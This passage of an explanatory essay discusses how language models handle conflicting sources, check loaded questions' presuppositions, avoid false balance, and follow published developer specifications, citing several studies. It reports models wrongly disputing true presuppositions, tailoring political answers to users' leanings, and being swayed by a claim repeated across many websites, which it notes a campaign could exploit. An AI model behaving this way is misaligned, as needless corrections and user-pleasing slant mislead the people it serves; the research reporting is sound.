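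The test setup made conflicts harder to report, though. The instructions told the models to answer with only the full name, which discourages mentioning a second one, and the models that can think used their lowest thinking setting. When Östling and Kurfalı removed the instruction in a smaller experiment, the models reported more conflicts but still missed a large majority. Models do better when told to look for contradictions. Östling and Kurfalı cite work by Lovering and colleagues in which the best models, given that instruction and told to reason step by step, found about 60% of the contradictions the researchers had inserted. Telling a model to report disagreements is therefore an easy improvement, but it leaves many conflicts unreported.

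Since the models usually gave only one name, Östling and Kurfalı swapped the languages of the two sentences to see whether the choice changed. Most models chose the name in the Russian article less often than chance would predict, and several favoured the Chinese one. Models developed in China and in the West had similar preferences. Models also generally favoured the article in the language of the question. When the press of two countries reports a subject differently, searching in both languages might therefore still give each user the local version.

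According to Östling and Kurfalı, Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim could make models prefer it to a conflicting claim from a more credible source. Changing the prompt alone did not fix this, but further training reduced it. A campaign that publishes the same story on many websites could exploit this preference.

### Checking what a question assumes

A model with retrieval may still not use what it finds to challenge a loaded question. Developers can add one step that lists the question's presuppositions and a second that checks whether each is true, before the model answers or corrects the user. In August 2026, *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* compared several versions of this method with answering the question directly. Most of the models it tested were open, with roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the largest was Gemini 3 Flash.

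In almost every setting, the methods that caught more false presuppositions also disputed more true ones. To find out why, the researchers skipped the listing step and gave the models correct lists of presuppositions to judge. One set came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and the other from questions about cancer. The table shows how often the models judged them correctly:

| Model | False, Wikidata | True, Wikidata | False, cancer | True, cancer |
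|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.3% | 74.0% | 93% | 32.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with web search | 93.7% | 76.3% | 96% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.0% | 22.7% | 97% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 8B with four retrieved passages | 95.0% | 44.3% | 94% | 42.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 96.3% | 15.0% | 100% | 17.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B with four retrieved passages | 81.7% | 42.3% | 93% | 8.6% |

Without documents, the small models come close to rejecting every presupposition, which would score 100% on the false ones and 0% on the true ones. The researchers conclude that the checkers reject whatever they can't prove. Four retrieved passages usually helped the small models accept more true facts from Wikidata, but giving them every available passage often made their results worse. With four passages, reasoning lowered Gemini's acceptance of true Wikidata presuppositions from 67.7% to 53.0%.

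These mistakes matter because most questions contain no false presupposition. The researchers labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found a false presupposition in about 13%. Suppose 100 people each ask a question with one presupposition, and 13 of the presuppositions are false. At Gemini's Wikidata rates without documents, the check would catch 12 of the 13 but also reject about 23 of the 87 true ones, so about two in three of its corrections would be wrong. At the rates for cancer, it would make about 58 wrong corrections and 12 right ones.

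The researchers used the 13% to combine the two kinds of question into one score:

$$V = 0.13\,V_F + 0.87\,V_T.$$

$V_F$ is the average score, from 1 to 5, for handling false presuppositions, and $V_T$ is the score for leaving true ones alone. A method must gain about 6.7 points on $V_F$ to offset losing one point on $V_T$. By this measure, answering directly was the best method, even though it rarely challenged a false presupposition.

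This isn't a good reason to give up on checking. With only 100 questions, the true share of false presuppositions could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 21%, and the researchers expect it to be higher in medicine and law, where people know less about the subject. The score also treats an unnecessary correction as just as bad as an accepted falsehood, though a patient who wrongly believes that a cancer is untreatable may suffer far more if the model accepts that belief. $V_T$ records only whether the model disputed a true presupposition, so the study doesn't show whether the rest of the answer was right.

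A better check would distinguish "this is false" from "I couldn't confirm this". On obscure subjects, where a model can rarely prove anything, the model could answer the question and mention the doubt. That would probably annoy users less than a false correction and would still warn those whose assumption was wrong.

### False balance

When sources disagree, a model can present several accounts instead of picking one. This works for the cause of Benazir Bhutto's death, for which officials gave two explanations. But listing al-Qaeda and the US government as two theories of who carried out the September 11 attacks is false balance, because it presents a settled fact as open. Such an answer can mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true, for example if it says only that some people believe the US government was responsible.

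Liu and Roth separate factual conflicts from conflicts of opinion, and a model needs to do the same before deciding how to answer. Two questions can sort most disputes:

1. Would the two sides still disagree if they agreed on all the relevant facts? If so, the dispute is at least partly about values, and the model should describe the main positions fairly.
2. If not, is the available evidence good enough to settle the matter? If it is, the model should state the answer and mention the rival claim only to explain why it is wrong. If it isn't, the model should give the competing accounts, with the evidence for each, and make clear that nobody knows.

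The September 11 attacks and Bhutto's death are both factual matters, but evidence has settled the first, while the two announcements leave the second open. Whether there is a duty to donate blood is a dispute over values, because people could agree about every medical risk and still disagree about the duty. Many political questions involve both facts and values. Whether immigration lowers wages is a factual question, but whether a country should accept lower wages in return for other benefits is a question of values, and a good answer would treat the two separately.

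Sources sometimes seem to conflict only because the question is ambiguous. Liu and Roth give the example of George Washington's occupation. One page describes a president and another a jazz trombonist of the same name, and both are right. They cite a study by Min and colleagues in which more than half of a set of natural questions were ambiguous in some way. In these cases, a model can give both answers or ask which one the user means without creating false balance.

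The test's weak point is its second question, because the model judges the evidence using knowledge from the same training text that may have misled it. If most of that text consistently supports the same false claim, the model may conclude that the evidence has established it. The model can also mistake many copies of one claim for agreement among independent sources. Sorting disputes this way therefore reduces false balance only where the model's knowledge of the subject is already fairly accurate.

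For disputes over values, the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* proposes measuring an answer's fairness by asking people on each side whether it fairly represents their view. Researchers would then choose the answer with the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. Using this measure on factual disputes could encourage false balance. People who think the US government planned the September 11 attacks would probably disapprove of an answer that calls the theory false, so a model could win their approval only by treating the matter as an open question.

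### What developers intend and what tests have measured

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, built around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. This means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). On contested subjects, the model should be objective by default. It can take a side when asked, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, but it shouldn't assume users want it to based on what it thinks they want to hear.

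By that standard, a question about "the Kiev regime" should get the same answer as one about "the Ukrainian government", because partisan vocabulary isn't a request to take a side. Requests for a one-sided article supporting a false claim are harder. The user has openly asked for one perspective, but the article could mislead readers who don't know it is deliberately one-sided.

Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. It relies more on explaining why Claude should act in certain ways, with firm rules for some high-stakes cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) says the Spec sets out principles and rules of action, while the constitution emphasises character and virtue, and thinks the Spec's new version may have widened this difference. Outsiders can test a default such as objectivity more easily, but it doesn't settle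 which questions are still open, so both approaches depend on the model's judgement in the cases where false balance is most likely. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

These documents describe aims, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Spec. In March 2026 it released tests of how well models follow the Spec, described in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), but those tests predate the new version by seven months.

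For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, OpenAI designed a test of about 500 prompts on 100 topics and ran it on its own models, including GPT-5. The answers stayed close to objective when the prompts were neutral or slightly slanted and showed moderate bias when they were emotionally charged. The bias was usually personal opinion, one-sided coverage or language that heightened the user's own emotion. In the independent experiment by Macmillan-Scott and colleagues, all ten models gave different answers to liberal and conservative users, which is close to what the Spec's default forbids.

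Both tests measure slant, so neither shows how often the models stated something false. They would probably also miss false balance, since an answer can treat both sides equally and still wrongly present a settled question as open.
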